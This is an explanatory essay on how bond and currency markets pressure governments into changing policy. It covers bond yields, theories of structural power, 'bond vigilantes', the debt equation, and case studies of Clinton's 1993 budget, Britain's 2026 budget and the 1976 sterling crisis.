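# When financial markets force governments to change policy, and whether AI-run systems could do the same

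## Government bonds, yields and the idea of a structural constraint

Governments that spend more than they collect in taxes borrow the difference, mostly by selling bonds to investors. Because they have to keep selling bonds, they depend on people they cannot command. This dependence usually has little visible effect on policy, but occasionally the effect is large. France's Socialist government gave up its expansionary programme in 1983. In 2015, Greece's Syriza government accepted the kind of austerity it had campaigned against. In 2022, Britain's Conservative government withdrew most of its planned tax cuts within weeks of announcing them. In each case, many observers said that "the markets" had forced the change. This pattern is usually called market discipline. Investors raise a government's borrowing costs, or withdraw funds, in response to its policy, and the government changes course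 as a result. The main difficulty is showing that the investors' response caused the government to change course.

### Bonds and yields

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell before it is repaid. In Northeastern University's *Are world governments in hock to bond markets?*, the economist Marianna Koli compares it to an IOU, with the government taking money now and issuing a document that states the repayment plan, the interest rate and the length of the loan. Investors trade bonds every day, and the prices change even though the promised payments stay the same.

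Suppose a government sells a bond for £100 that will pay £104 in a year. The buyer earns 4%, and this annual return at the current price is the bond's yield. The next day investors start to worry about inflation, and the holder can sell the bond for only £98. The new owner will still receive £104, a gain of £6 on £98, so the yield is now about 6.1%. Because the payment is fixed, a lower price means a higher yield. Traders measure such changes in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, and would call this a rise of about 212. The calculation is longer for bonds with many years to run, but their prices and yields also move in opposite directions, and a given rise in yield lowers the price by more.

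The government still owes £104 on the bond it has already sold, whatever happens to the yield. But it will have to pay more when it next borrows, because nobody will lend to it at 4% while its existing bonds offer 6.1%. How quickly the higher yield raises the government's interest bill therefore depends on how much debt is about to fall due.

Governments usually repay maturing bonds by selling new ones rather than out of taxes, so even a government with a balanced budget has to go back to investors. According to the *Global Debt Report 2026* (2026) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), central governments in its 38 mostly rich member countries borrowed about $17 trillion in 2025, including about $13.5 trillion to replace old debt. The United States accounted for 70% of this refinancing, so the totals are a poor guide to a typical country. The average member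 had to refinance debt worth about 7% of its GDP. Paying that debt off instead would have required a budget surplus of the same size, far more than most governments could get through a parliament.

When long-term yields rose in 2025, many governments responded by borrowing for shorter periods, so they have to refinance sooner. Treasury bills, which mature within a year, make up 15% of outstanding debt but nearly half of annual borrowing. Borrowing this way usually saves interest at first, but if investors turn against a government, it has to pay the higher yield earlier.

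Foreign investors held 28% of the government bonds of the United States, the euro area and Japan in 2025, according to the OECD. Domestic central banks held 20%, down from 30% in 2021 but up from 9% in 2007. Banks, investment funds, insurers, pension funds and households own most of the rest. These groups respond differently to price changes. A pension fund typically buys a bond to match payments it will owe decades later, and holds on to it. A central bank that buys bonds to steer the economy gives little weight to their price. Hedge funds, which trade for quick gains and often with borrowed money, watch prices closely. More than half of the government issuers that the OECD surveyed regard hedge funds as marginal buyers, whose demand sets the price of the last bonds sold. As central banks reduce their holdings, governments rely more on price-sensitive buyers, and yields become more likely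 to jump on bad news, though a jump in yields does not by itself change policy.

### Constraint without a lobbyist

A structural constraint is a limit on a government that comes from its dependence on resources others control. Nobody has to lobby or give orders for it to apply. The scholars who developed the idea were thinking mainly of factories and jobs, and only secondarily of bonds.

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the idea of a structural constraint its best-known image in a 1982 article, "The Market as Prison". Farrelly's *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007) summarises the argument as saying that many reforms of the market automatically trigger a punishment, either unemployment or a sluggish economy. A government could double the minimum wage overnight, but no serious party proposes it, because mass unemployment and capital flight would outweigh the gain.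 Nobody has to intend the punishment. A government in a market economy cannot order firms to invest or hire, and can only offer them incentives to do so.

The sociologist Fred Block had worked out the mechanism in more detail in a 1977 essay, "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule", reprinted in his *Revising state theory* (1987). Block argued that officials would behave in much the same way even if capitalists had no hold over them, which was how fellow Marxists explained policy. In his account, officials need a reasonable level of economic activity because a slump cuts tax revenue and the capacity to borrow, and because voters desert a government that presides over one. Private investors decide most of that activity, so together they hold a veto over policy, even though each is thinking only about profit. Block acknowledges that firms lobby and donate, but calls this "the icing on the cake".

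Block also described what tends to happen when a reforming left-wing government takes office. Speculators first sell the currency because they expect inflation. The government can then reassure business by returning to orthodox policy. If it presses on instead, capital leaves and foreign lenders hold back. The government imposes price and exchange controls to protect itself, but these alarm domestic firms, which stop investing, and the government falls amid unemployment and shortages. None of this requires a conspiracy. Block drew the scenario from several twentieth-century cases, including Salvador Allende's Chile, so it does not test his argument. Investors' veto is also a good deal weaker than the word suggests, because the state's role in the economy kept growing throughout the century. Block's explanation was that pressure from workers and officials' own interest in a larger state often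 overcame business resistance.

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, modeled the theory formally and found that its simple form is false. Once a suitable set of taxes and transfers is in place, almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued private investment. But a policy that would do no harm once in force can still reduce investment before it takes effect, because an owner who expects a heavier tax next year has a reason to take money out this year. On this view, the constraint is tightest between announcement and implementation. The model concerns investment in production, but the point about timing applies strongly to government debt, since a bondholder can sell within minutes of a budget speech, much faster than a manufacturer can move a plant.

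Political scientists call lobbying, campaign donations and the capture of public agencies instrumental power, to distinguish them from structural power. Threats fall somewhere between. When a company warns a minister that it will move its headquarters unless the government drops a tax, its leverage comes from the jobs it controls, but the minister can bargain over its demand. The minister cannot bargain with thousands of bondholders who sell because each expects a lower price, since they have made no demand. Real disputes often mix the two, which is why Babic, Huijzer and colleagues (2022), in *How does business power operate?*, object to drawing the line too rigidly. They also take up a point from the political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, who treat the withdrawal of investment as a signal rather than a dictate. It can push a problem up the agenda and rule out some options,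 but it doesn't determine what the government does instead. A finance minister who faces rising yields still has a political choice between, for example, cutting spending, raising taxes and asking the central bank for help.

Business does not always win, either. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, observes that the older theory had trouble explaining how often business loses, and prefers to think of business and the state as dependent on each other. Babic and colleagues give the example of the Dutch government's plan to abolish a dividend tax. The plan would have benefited several large multinationals, but it collapsed in 2018 before it took effect. Bondholders depend on the state too, because a pension fund that sells its government's bonds has to find something else as safe to hold.

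### "Bond vigilantes"

The American market economist Edward Yardeni coined the term "bond vigilantes". Yardeni (2018), in *Predicting the Markets*, dates it to his weekly commentary of 27 July 1983, titled "Bond Investors Are the Economy's Bond Vigilantes". He wrote that if the fiscal and monetary authorities would not regulate the economy, bond investors would: "The economy will be run by vigilantes in the credit markets." The term now covers investors who sell a government's bonds because they object to its fiscal or inflation policy. Despite the name, Yardeni says that bond investors are protecting their returns from inflation and do not have regulating the economy in mind. In that respect they resemble Block's investors.

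Yardeni says the vigilantes were at their most powerful during Bill Clinton's presidency. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 5.19% in October 1993 to 8.05% in November 1994. Yardeni attributes the rise to worry about federal spending, and the administration worked with Congress to reduce the deficit. Clinton's adviser James Carville joked that he would like to come back as the bond market because "you can intimidate everybody". Two facts complicate this account. Clinton had signed his main deficit-reduction law in August 1993, before that rise in yields began. And during 1994 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was raising its own interest rate, which pushes up bond yields whatever investors think of the budget.

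The term "bond vigilantes" has also been applied to things that are not market discipline. As a test of his concept, Yardeni cites a 2015 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which found that inflation-targeting countries with bond markets had inflation three to four percentage points lower than those without. In that paper's model, however, wealthy bondholders bring inflation down by lobbying, which is instrumental power. Journalists use the term even more loosely. In a forum with the economist J. Bradford DeLong (2025) and others, Yardeni remarked that almost every time yields jump somewhere in the world, a reporter calls to ask whether the vigilantes are behind it. *Bond Vigilantes Hit Another Homerun*, published in his own newsletter, Yardeni QuickTakes, credits them with a perfect record, at least in American markets, but such a record usually means that the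 concept is too loosely defined for anything to count as a failure.

### A test for market discipline

A stricter definition needs conditions that an episode can fail. Here an episode counts as market discipline only if it meets all five of these:

1. The government had announced a policy or begun to carry it out.
2. Bond yields, the exchange rate or another market price moved, and the timing and the news tie the move to that policy.
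3. The move imposed a cost that the government could not absorb.
4. The government withdrew or replaced the policy.
5. There is reason to think it would not have done so otherwise.

The order of events rules out some apparent cases of markets forcing a policy change. Before the British budget of November 2025, the Treasury appeared to be preparing to raise income tax, then dropped the idea. Yields on gilts (British government bonds) jumped, which added £5.5 billion to future interest payments, according to Northeastern University's account. The reversal came before the jump in yields, and investors were reacting to it. They had apparently wanted the tax rise.

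Whether a cost is too large to absorb is a matter of degree. The economist Mark Hooker, in the same account, points out that investors often tolerate enormous deficits, and that there is a breaking point but "nobody quite knows where". Ministers don't know either, so they act on their estimate of what higher yields will do to them. The political scientist Tasha Fairfield, whose work Babic and colleagues discuss, argues that structural power depends on such perceptions, whatever the real effect would have been. A government can therefore change policy to avoid a cost it could have borne, so the size of the cost and the government's belief about it need separate evidence.

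The last condition is the hardest to establish because it concerns something that did not happen. A government under pressure from investors is usually under pressure from others too, such as rebellious legislators or coalition partners threatening to leave. Bad economic news can also push yields up and wreck the case for a policy, without either effect causing the other. For example, Fortune (2025) claimed that bond vigilantes killed Donald Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs. Treasury yields did rise sharply in the days before Trump paused most of those tariffs in April 2025, but share prices had also collapsed and business leaders were protesting loudly. The bond sell-off may have been decisive, but the order of events alone cannot show that it was.

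Expectations also make it hard to judge the strength of the constraint from market moves. Investors who are confident that a government will back down have less reason to sell, so the market may move little even when the constraint is strong. A large move may mean only that investors believed the government would hold firm. The OECD describes a related problem in its discussion of how different investors respond to yields: prices and quantities are determined at the same time, so researchers need special methods to separate cause from effect. Those methods need many observations, and forced reversals are rare. Babic and colleagues report that some studies of structural power take a well-defined case in which business got its way and rule out lobbying and other explanations until only the structural one remains. Their conclusions may be wrong if they overlook an alternative explanation. Records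 of what ministers said in private help, as does evidence that the government badly wanted to keep the policy. Public statements help less, since a minister may find it convenient to blame the markets.

By design, the test also misses adjustments made in advance, which Woll (2016) notes can happen when structural power leads others to anticipate a reaction. A finance minister who expects a sell-off may never propose the policy, leaving no announcement, market move or reversal to examine. Any count of episodes will therefore understate how much the constraint matters, and the episodes themselves can't show by how much.

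Pressure attributed to "the bond market" often comes from others. In the best-known cases, some of it came from currency traders, who sold francs or pounds and drained a country's foreign reserves. Some came from official creditors, such as the International Monetary Fund or other governments, which attached policy conditions to their loans. Some came from central banks, which can choose whether to buy a government's bonds or keep its commercial banks supplied with cash. Who applied the pressure affects whether the constraint was structural, since Block and Lindblom thought such a constraint could work without anyone giving orders. Traders who sell a currency don't set conditions for the government to meet. A creditor or central bank makes a collective decision and can state what it wants in return, which is much closer to giving orders. An analysis of each case must therefore identify who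 applied the pressure before assessing how much there was.

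## How a rise in yields reaches a government's budget

In the simplest kind of market pressure, investors pay less for a government's bonds, so the government pays more to borrow and ministers have less left for everything else. This requires no lender setting conditions and no decision by a central bank. The extra cost builds up over years, but ministers may have to respond within weeks.

### From the market to the interest bill

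A government starts paying higher yields when it next sells bonds. On 3 November 2026 the British government sold £3.25 billion of gilts that mature in March 2037. They pay fixed interest of £4.625 a year for every £100 that the government will repay in 2037. According to Morningstar's *U.K. Sells 3.25 Billion Pounds in March 2037 Green Gilts* (2026), buyers paid an average of £94.92 for each £100, for a yield of 5.268%. A yield one percentage point higher would have cost the government roughly £31 million more a year until 2037.

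Suppose a government has debt equal to 100% of GDP and refinances one eighth of it at the start of each year, and that yields rise by one percentage point and stay there. In the first year the government pays the extra point on debt worth 12.5% of GDP, which costs it 0.125% of GDP. In the second year it pays the extra point on a quarter of its debt, which costs 0.25% of GDP. It pays the full cost, 1% of GDP a year, only from the eighth year, once it has replaced all its old bonds. In Britain that would be about £32 billion a year. New borrowing, which this example leaves out, makes the cost rise sooner.

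Britain refinances more slowly than this. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent fiscal forecaster, expects maturing gilts to average 5.2% of GDP a year, or about one eighteenth of the debt. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (October 2026) also breaks down why it expected higher debt interest than it had in March, before conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices.

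| Extra debt interest since the March forecast, £ billion | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | 2028-29 | 2029-30 | 2030-31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher inflation | 12.3 | 6.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Higher Bank Rate | 3.5 | 8.9 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Higher gilt yields | 0.4 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Inflation raises the government's interest bill almost at once because the payments on some gilts rise with retail prices. A rise in Bank Rate, the Bank of England's own interest rate, also raises the bill quickly, because the Bank pays that rate on the money it created to buy gilts and the government covers the Bank's losses. Higher gilt yields, which are what investors charge for new loans, add only £0.4 billion in the first year. Most of the immediate increase therefore came from inflation.

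The delay depends on choices governments made years earlier. Britain, like many other countries, has recently sold more short-dated debt. In 2031-32 it must repay £229 billion of gilts, including £92 billion from the record sales of the pandemic years, when yields were very low.

### The debt equation

Whether a government can carry a larger interest bill depends on how fast its economy grows. Economists summarise the relationship in one equation:

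change in debt ratio = (r − g)/(1 + g) × debt ratio − primary balance

The debt ratio is government debt divided by GDP, and the ratio on the right-hand side is last year's. Here r is the average interest rate on all outstanding government debt, and g is the growth rate of GDP, including inflation. The primary balance is revenue minus all spending except interest, as a share of GDP, so a surplus reduces debt.

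The equation follows from the fact that this year's debt is last year's debt plus interest, minus the primary balance. Dividing by this year's GDP, which has grown by g, and subtracting last year's debt-to-GDP ratio gives the change in the ratio.

Suppose a government's debt is 100% of GDP, the average interest rate on that debt is 4%, and the economy grows 3.5% a year. The government then needs a primary surplus of about 0.5% of GDP to hold its debt ratio steady. If the average rate rises to 5%, it needs about 1.4%. But the average covers both old and new bonds, so a one-point jump in market yields takes years to raise it by one point.

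For three decades after the Second World War, Britain's growth rate exceeded the interest rate on its debt. The government could have run primary deficits averaging 5% of GDP without raising the debt ratio, and the ratio actually fell fast. The OBR now expects the interest rate minus the growth rate (r − g) to rise from −1.1 points in 2025-26 to 0.4 points in 2031-32. The primary surplus needed to stabilise debt rises with it, from 0.4% to 1.5% of GDP. The equation alone would give about 0.4% for 2031-32. Much of the difference comes from things that add to debt without counting as a deficit, such as student loans.

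A government's budget can be more sensitive to growth than to yields. The OBR estimates that a one-point rise in gilt yields and Bank Rate would add £13 billion to the current deficit in 2029-30, while growth 0.1 points lower from 2027-28 would add £5 billion. Higher yields can also slow growth, because banks base mortgage and business loan rates partly on them. But if yields rise only because investors expect more inflation, cash GDP is likely to grow faster too, which would offset part of the effect on the debt ratio.

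### Why the politics is faster than the cost

Many governments set themselves budget rules, and their fiscal headroom is the margin by which forecasters expect them to meet those rules. Britain's main rule requires day-to-day spending to be no higher than revenue in 2029-30. In October 2026 the Office for Budget Responsibility put the headroom at £15 billion, down from £22 billion at the budget eleven months earlier. The average since 2010 is close to £30 billion. A one-percentage-point rise in yields and Bank Rate would use up nearly all of the £15 billion.

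Higher market interest rates since March added £3.9 billion to the interest bill for 2026-27, but £10.8 billion to the bill for 2029-30, the year that counts for the rule. A chancellor has to deal with the second figure as soon as it appears in a forecast, years before the interest is due. The timing can be rather arbitrary. The OBR took the interest rates for its October forecast from the five working days to 15 September, so one week's trading affected plans for the next five years.

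The headroom figure is less precise than it looks. The OBR's three-year-ahead borrowing forecasts have typically been off by £34 billion, more than twice the headroom, and the OBR gave the government a 56% chance of meeting its rule. Investors still react to the figure. In November 2025 the OBR accidentally published its budget forecast early, revealing £22 billion of headroom. Jackson (2025), in *Gilts swing as Budget reveals more fiscal headroom but growth downgrades*, reported that the ten-year gilt yield dropped from 4.500% to 4.419% within minutes. It then rose to 4.562% as investors took in the weaker growth forecast.

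Governments write these rules and can rewrite them, so the limit is partly self-imposed. A chancellor who wants to loosen a rule has to guess whether investors would demand higher interest on the country's debt. If the chancellor thinks they would, the rule limits policy even when the government could easily afford the extra interest.

### When fear of default brings it about

Investors may also sell because they doubt that a government will repay, and the higher yield then makes repayment harder. The economist Guillermo Calvo modelled this in a 1988 paper, "Servicing the Public Debt". In the model, a government borrows now and later chooses between taxing its citizens to repay and repudiating part of the debt, openly or through inflation. Both options are costly. The more interest the government owes, the more tempting repudiation becomes, and investors who foresee this ask for more interest.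 The same government can therefore end up either borrowing at low interest and repaying, or borrowing at high interest and partly repudiating the debt.

As a simplified example, suppose a government needs to borrow £100 for a year from investors who would accept 4% on a safe loan. Next year it will be able to pay up to £120 if the economy does well, which has an 80% chance, and up to £106 if it does badly. If it owes more than it can pay, it defaults, and lenders recover only £60 after the disruption.

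The same government finances can lead to either of two outcomes, depending on what investors expect. If they expect full repayment, they charge 4% on a £100 loan. The government then owes £104, which it can pay in either case, so the investors are right. If they expect a default in the bad case, they need a promise of £115 to earn the same on average, since 80% of £115 plus 20% of £60 is £104. Owing £115 causes the government to default in the bad case, which makes this expectation correct as well.

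Fear can do this only to a government whose finances are middling. If the government could pay £115 even in a bad year, the pessimists would be wrong and competition would bring the rate back down. If it could pay only £100, it would default in a bad year even at 4%, and the high rate would reflect a risk that already existed. In practice, nobody knows the bad-year figure in advance, so it is impossible to tell from a high yield alone whether investors have caused the danger or noticed it.

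Long-dated debt protects a government considerably. The government in the example has to refinance all its debt at once, but one that refinances an eighth each year can withstand a short panic, because investors would have to stay frightened for years to raise its average interest rate very far. A central bank that stands ready to buy the bonds can also prevent the bad outcome, if investors believe it will act.

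### The United States in 1993

Bill Clinton won the 1992 election promising a middle-class tax cut, more public investment, and a halving of the deficit, which had reached $290 billion that year. His advisers told him that halving the deficit had to come first. The Federal Reserve had already cut its own interest rate to 3%, yet thirty-year government bonds still yielded about 7.4%. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, met Clinton in December 1992 and argued that fear of future deficits and inflation was keeping long-term rates high.

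The argument was mainly about private borrowing, not the government's interest bill. Tax rises and spending cuts normally slow an economy, but if they also brought down long-term interest rates, cheaper mortgages and business loans might make up for the lost demand. Bob Woodward's book *The Agenda* (1994) describes a meeting in January 1993 at which an exasperated Clinton asked whether his programme and his re-election depended on the Federal Reserve and a bunch of bond traders, and his advisers agreed that they did.

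Clinton dropped the middle-class tax cut in February. Senate Republicans blocked most of a separate $16 billion stimulus bill in April. The main package, the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act, became law in August. The House passed it by 218 to 216, and Vice-President Al Gore broke a tie in the Senate. No Republican in either chamber voted for it. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, projected that it would reduce deficits by $433 billion over five years. More than half of the reduction came from higher taxes, including a rise in the top income tax rate from 31% to 39.6%.

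The ten-year yield did fall, from an average of about 6.9% in November 1992 to 6.0% in March 1993 and 5.3% in October. More than half of the fall came before Congress had passed anything. That timing is consistent with investors anticipating the package, but also with other causes. Ten-year yields in Germany and Britain also fell by more than a percentage point during 1993, and Clinton's budget can hardly explain most of that. The comparison is imperfect, because central banks in both countries were cutting short-term rates while the Federal Reserve held its own steady.

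The Federal Reserve economist Thomas Laubach estimated in 2009 that American long-term rates rise by about a quarter of a percentage point when the projected deficit grows by 1% of GDP. The savings in Clinton's package averaged a little over 1% of GDP a year and were larger in the later years. On that estimate, the package lowered yields by between a quarter and half a point, but yields actually fell by about one and a half points. The package probably helped, but it was not the main cause.

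The rebound in yields during 1994 makes it even harder to explain their earlier fall as a reward for cutting the deficit. The deficit was shrinking that year, yet yields ended up higher than before Clinton took office. Bond prices fell across the rich world as the Federal Reserve raised its rate from 3% to 5.5%.

The bond market still seems to have influenced Clinton. He gave up a promise that he wanted to keep, and the reported private conversation is better evidence of why than any public statement. But investors had not sold bonds in response to his plans, so this was not market discipline in the strict sense. Clinton was betting on what investors would do if he changed course. Voters were also pushing him to cut the deficit. Ross Perot had won 19% of the presidential vote in 1992 after campaigning largely on the issue, and Clinton might have cut the deficit anyway, though perhaps by less.

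### Britain in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Andy Burnham took over as Labour prime minister, with John Healey as chancellor (not Denis Healey, the Labour chancellor who turned to the International Monetary Fund in 1976). Burnham wanted to give households "breathing space" on the cost of living. On 2 September the ten-year gilt yield reached about 5.27%, its highest in 18 years, according to Business Quarter's *Gilt surge tightens UK fiscal headroom* (2026). Days later the government sold thirty-year gilts at a yield of 5.8168%, the highest at such a sale since comparable records began in 1998, according to Business Quarter's *UK gilt sale locks in record yield* (2026).

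Investors placed £87.2 billion of orders for £4.25 billion of gilts. Such totals overstate demand, since investors often ask for more than they expect to get, but Britain's problem was plainly the interest rate it had to pay, not a lack of willing lenders.

Much of the rise in yields came from abroad. Between late February and 20 October, the ten-year yield rose by about 1¼ percentage points in Britain, and yields rose in every other member of the G7 group of large rich economies. The OBR found that the British increase was within the range of the others, and concluded that recent movements largely reflected common causes. It pointed to energy prices and the interest rates investors expected central banks to set in response. It also noted that some commentators blamed large deficits and competition for funds from AI investment.

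British yields have been among the highest in the G7 since 2022, after a decade in the middle of the group. According to the OBR, the likely causes are mostly domestic. Inflation has been higher and more persistent in Britain than elsewhere in the G7, and net debt rose by 19 percentage points of GDP between 2019 and 2025, compared with an average of 5 points in the other members. Pension funds and the Bank of England have also been reducing their holdings of gilts. Even so, ten-year gilt yields have averaged around 6% since 1935, so yields in 2026 look extreme mainly in comparison with the very low rates of the 2010s.

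A largely global shock can still narrow a government's choices at home. On 4 September 2026, the Resolution Foundation's *Who's afraid of the big band bond vigilantes?* observed that extra help for households was becoming harder to deliver as the conflict in the Middle East pushed up gilt yields. Higher interest rates had used up money that might have paid for that help, whether or not investors objected to it.

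Investors did object to some of Healey's reported plans. *Healey Borrowing Plan Rattles Gilt Markets as Headroom Narrows* (Holloway, 2026) cited press reports that he was considering borrowing an extra £9 billion a year for infrastructure, housing and business investment. Fixed-income investors warned that yields could drift higher. Later that month, *Healey plan to slash headroom would 'not be received well'* (Lyon, 2026) reported similar warnings against reducing his headroom.

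The extra gilts alone would not have justified much alarm. Turko and Preston (2026), in *How elastic is the gilt market?*, estimate that when investors sell 1% of all gilts, the ten-year yield rises by about 3.2 basis points. Borrowing of £9 billion is about 0.3% of Britain's debt, which would imply a rise of roughly one basis point for each year of the plan. They also find that the effect of a given sale has grown over recent decades, as investors have become less responsive to price. But on their figures, investors would still have to sell almost a third of all gilts to raise yields by a full percentage point through sales alone. Yields usually move sharply only when news changes what most investors are willing to pay, and this can include news about a chancellor's attitude to his own rules.

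Healey's budget of 28 October was cautious. It offered a £100 rebate on council tax, a local property tax, for most homes in England, along with temporary relief on electricity bills and another freeze in fuel duty. It raised taxes on banks, savers and landlords. The budget and other decisions made since March added £6.3 billion to borrowing in 2026-27 and £7 billion the year after, then reduced it from 2029-30. More than half of the £9.3 billion reduction in 2031-32 came from assuming lower departmental spending that year. The budget did not include extra borrowing on the scale of the reported plan. It cut planned capital spending by £0.9 billion a year but gave more money to two state bodies that lend and invest.

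Investors reacted calmly to Healey's Budget. Norman (2026), in *Healey avoids bond market backlash with ‘placeholder Budget’*, reported that the ten-year yield fell by two basis points that day and the thirty-year yield by six. Bryn Jones, a bond fund manager at Rathbones, stressed that there had been no significant surprise. The small move is weak evidence of what investors thought of the policies, because they had already expected them. Five days earlier, Lyon (2026), in *Autumn Budget 2026*, had reported that nobody expected Healey to do anything disruptive.

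Ten-year gilt yields fell by almost 25 basis points in the fortnight after the budget, more than yields in the United States or Germany, according to Deutsche Bank analysts cited in EconoTimes' *UK Gilt Yields Fall More Than Peers After Budget, Deutsche Bank Says* (2026). They fell even though the government had raised its planned gilt sales to £250.6 billion. The larger fall in Britain suggests that investors had been demanding extra yield on gilts because the budget might be looser, and stopped when it was not.

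It is harder to show that they caused the caution. The £9 billion plan came only from a press report, and Healey let his headroom shrink to £15 billion despite the warnings. He had other reasons to put off large decisions. Andrew Wishart, an economist at Berenberg whom Norman quotes, noted that the budget kept within Labour's 2024 manifesto promises as well as its borrowing limits. The Irish Times' *‘Steady as she goes’ UK budget fuels talk* (2026) reported persistent speculation about an early election. Fear of the bond market probably ruled out a much looser budget, but a chancellor without that fear might still have waited.

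Borrowing remained expensive despite the calm. *英国10年期国债收益率降至5.121%* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, put the ten-year gilt yield at 5.121% on 25 November, a two-week low. That was still about 0.65 percentage points higher than on the day of the previous year's budget.

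## Running out of foreign reserves: Britain in 1976 and France in 1983

A rise in yields takes years to affect most of a government's budget, but a country can run short of foreign money within weeks. Central banks hold foreign reserves, mainly dollars, other foreign currencies and gold, partly to support their own currency. When people want to sell more pounds than others want to buy, the Bank of England can buy the surplus, but it has to pay in dollars, which it cannot create.

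Suppose a central bank has promised to keep its currency at five francs to the dollar and holds $10 billion in reserves. If investors sell it 10 billion francs in a day, it pays out $2 billion, and five such days would empty its reserves. Well before then, other investors have good reason to join in. Someone who borrows francs and exchanges them for German marks gains about 8% if the mark then rises 8% against the franc. If the exchange rate doesn't change, they lose only the difference between French and German interest for a few weeks. To deter investors who are certain the mark will rise that much within a month, interest on francs would have to be about 8 percentage points a month higher than on marks, or nearly 100 points a year.

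Firms with no wish to speculate add to the drain. When they expect the currency to fall, importers pay foreign suppliers early and exporters keep their earnings in dollars for as long as they can. Together, these precautions can take billions out of a central bank's reserves.

A government whose reserves are running low has four options. It can let the currency fall, which makes imports more expensive. It can restrict imports or the movement of money abroad, which risks retaliation. It can raise interest rates, which attracts foreign money but hurts borrowers at home. Or it can borrow reserves from other governments or from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency. The IMF usually requires policy changes in return for a loan, a practice called conditionality. Britain in 1976 and France between 1981 and 1983 used all four options.

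### Britain: a fall that went too far

The pound had floated since 1972, so the Labour government had no official exchange rate to defend. It still spent reserves to support the pound, because a falling pound raised prices. To control inflation, Labour relied mainly on an agreement with the trade unions to hold down wages, which the unions might abandon if prices rose faster. David Howard, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, explained this in briefing notes of November 1976, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *United Kingdom General, 1971-77 (2)*.

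Early in the year, however, the Treasury had wanted the pound to fall. Rogers (2009), in *The Politics of Economic Policy Making in Britain*, used government archives to show that in February officials favoured a depreciation of about 20% to make exports more competitive, though they thought only 10% was feasible that year. In early March the Bank of England sold pounds to stop the currency from rising, then cut its interest rate. Traders thought the Bank was pushing the pound down, and the pound dropped to $1.91. Denis Healey, the chancellor, told colleagues they should take any opportunity to let it float downward. By the end of September it had fallen to $1.65, according to Pickford (2016), in *Britain’s big bailout, December 15, 1976*.

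By then the government was trying to stop the fall. The "sterling balances", pounds that foreigners held in London and could sell at any time, made this harder. Central monetary institutions in oil-exporting countries cut theirs from £2.8 billion to £1.5 billion between December 1975 and September 1976, although private foreign holders slightly increased theirs. Howard thought that Britain's trade deficit and changes in the timing of commercial payments did even more to weaken the pound.

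Between March and mid-November the authorities spent a net $6.8 billion supporting the pound, which still lost 19% against the dollar. They had $4.7 billion of reserves left, but only because the government had borrowed heavily abroad. Its official foreign debt rose from £4.4 billion at the end of 1975 to £9.4 billion in October 1976, partly because the weaker pound made existing debts larger in sterling terms. The published reserves therefore hid much of the drain. William Keegan, a journalist who joined the Bank of England that year, recalled at a Strand Group seminar that the monthly losses were far worse than the press reported.

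In June, central banks of the Group of Ten (G10) rich countries had given Britain a six-month credit of $5.3 billion, according to GlobalCapital (2016). Britain had drawn $1.5 billion of it and had to repay that sum by 9 December.

The government was also struggling to borrow at home. OMFIF's *When Britain went bust* (2016), by the historian Richard Roberts, describes a "buyers strike" among the pension funds and insurers that normally bought gilts. They expected interest rates to rise and gilt prices to fall, so they waited. The Bank of England raised its Minimum Lending Rate from 9% in March to 15% in October, then a record, but many still did not buy.

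The way the Bank sold gilts made the strike worse. Howard explained that the Bank thought it unfair to sell gilts at one price and then at a lower one the next day, unless the market had fallen. Instead it tried to push interest rates so high that investors would expect them to come down. When it couldn't sell enough gilts outside the banking system, the government borrowed more from banks, which increased the money supply. Healey had forecast that the money supply would grow by 12%, and investors treated that figure as a target. The Bank might have found buyers sooner by cutting its prices, though the government would have paid more interest.

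### The IMF loan and the cabinet

On 28 September 1976 Healey was at Heathrow, on his way to the IMF's annual meeting, when he heard that the pound was plunging. He turned back, and the government announced that it would apply to the IMF for a record $3.9 billion loan. Rogers found that ministers had agreed to open talks with the IMF five days earlier, although the scene at the airport made the decision look like a sudden surrender. The loan was meant mainly to rebuild the reserves. According to OMFIF, repaying the G10 credit without it would have left Britain with only $2 billion in foreign currency.

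James Callaghan, the prime minister, addressed the Labour Party conference in Blackpool on the same day. He told delegates that Labour used to think a country could spend its way out of a recession, and that this "option no longer exists". He was rejecting Keynesian demand management, the practice of using public spending and tax cuts to keep employment high. *The Oratory of James Callaghan* (Meredith, 2013) credits the passage to Callaghan's son-in-law, the journalist Peter Jay. *The conspiracy to bring British Labour to heel 1976* (Mitchell) quotes an extract in which Callaghan also blamed unemployment on Britons paying themselves more than they produced. The IMF's negotiators arrived in London a month after the speech, so their conditions cannot explain it, but months of pressure on the pound may.

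The negotiations were mainly about the public sector borrowing requirement, which covered the borrowing of central government, local councils and nationalised industries. In July the Treasury had expected it to be £9 billion in the financial year 1977-78, but by November the forecast was about £11 billion. The IMF wanted £8 billion to £8.5 billion, and its team told Callaghan that even £9.5 billion would not convince "millions of bankers all over the world". By that argument, the IMF's target was partly an estimate of what private investors would accept.

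Labour was already divided over economic policy. OFCE's *Politics and public deficits* (2025) distinguishes a broadly Keynesian faction from a socialist one led by Tony Benn, the energy secretary, who wanted to nationalise more of industry. Most members of both factions opposed the cuts. When the cabinet discussed them on 23 November, Anthony Crosland, the foreign secretary and leading Keynesian, said nobody could reasonably defend borrowing as low as the IMF proposed. Callaghan looked for help abroad, but Gerald Ford, the American president, replied that intervening in the negotiations would be "inappropriate", according to documents in the Office of the Historian's *United Kingdom, 1973–1976*. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, could not help either.

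On 1 December the cabinet considered rival papers. Healey wanted borrowing of about £8.5 billion and said he had reached this figure independently of the IMF. Crosland wanted no substantial change in policy. He thought that if Britain threatened to restrict imports, its allies would be so alarmed that "the IMF cannot afford not to give us the loan". Peter Shore, the environment secretary, argued for limited import controls. Benn wanted import quotas, tighter exchange controls and state direction of investment.

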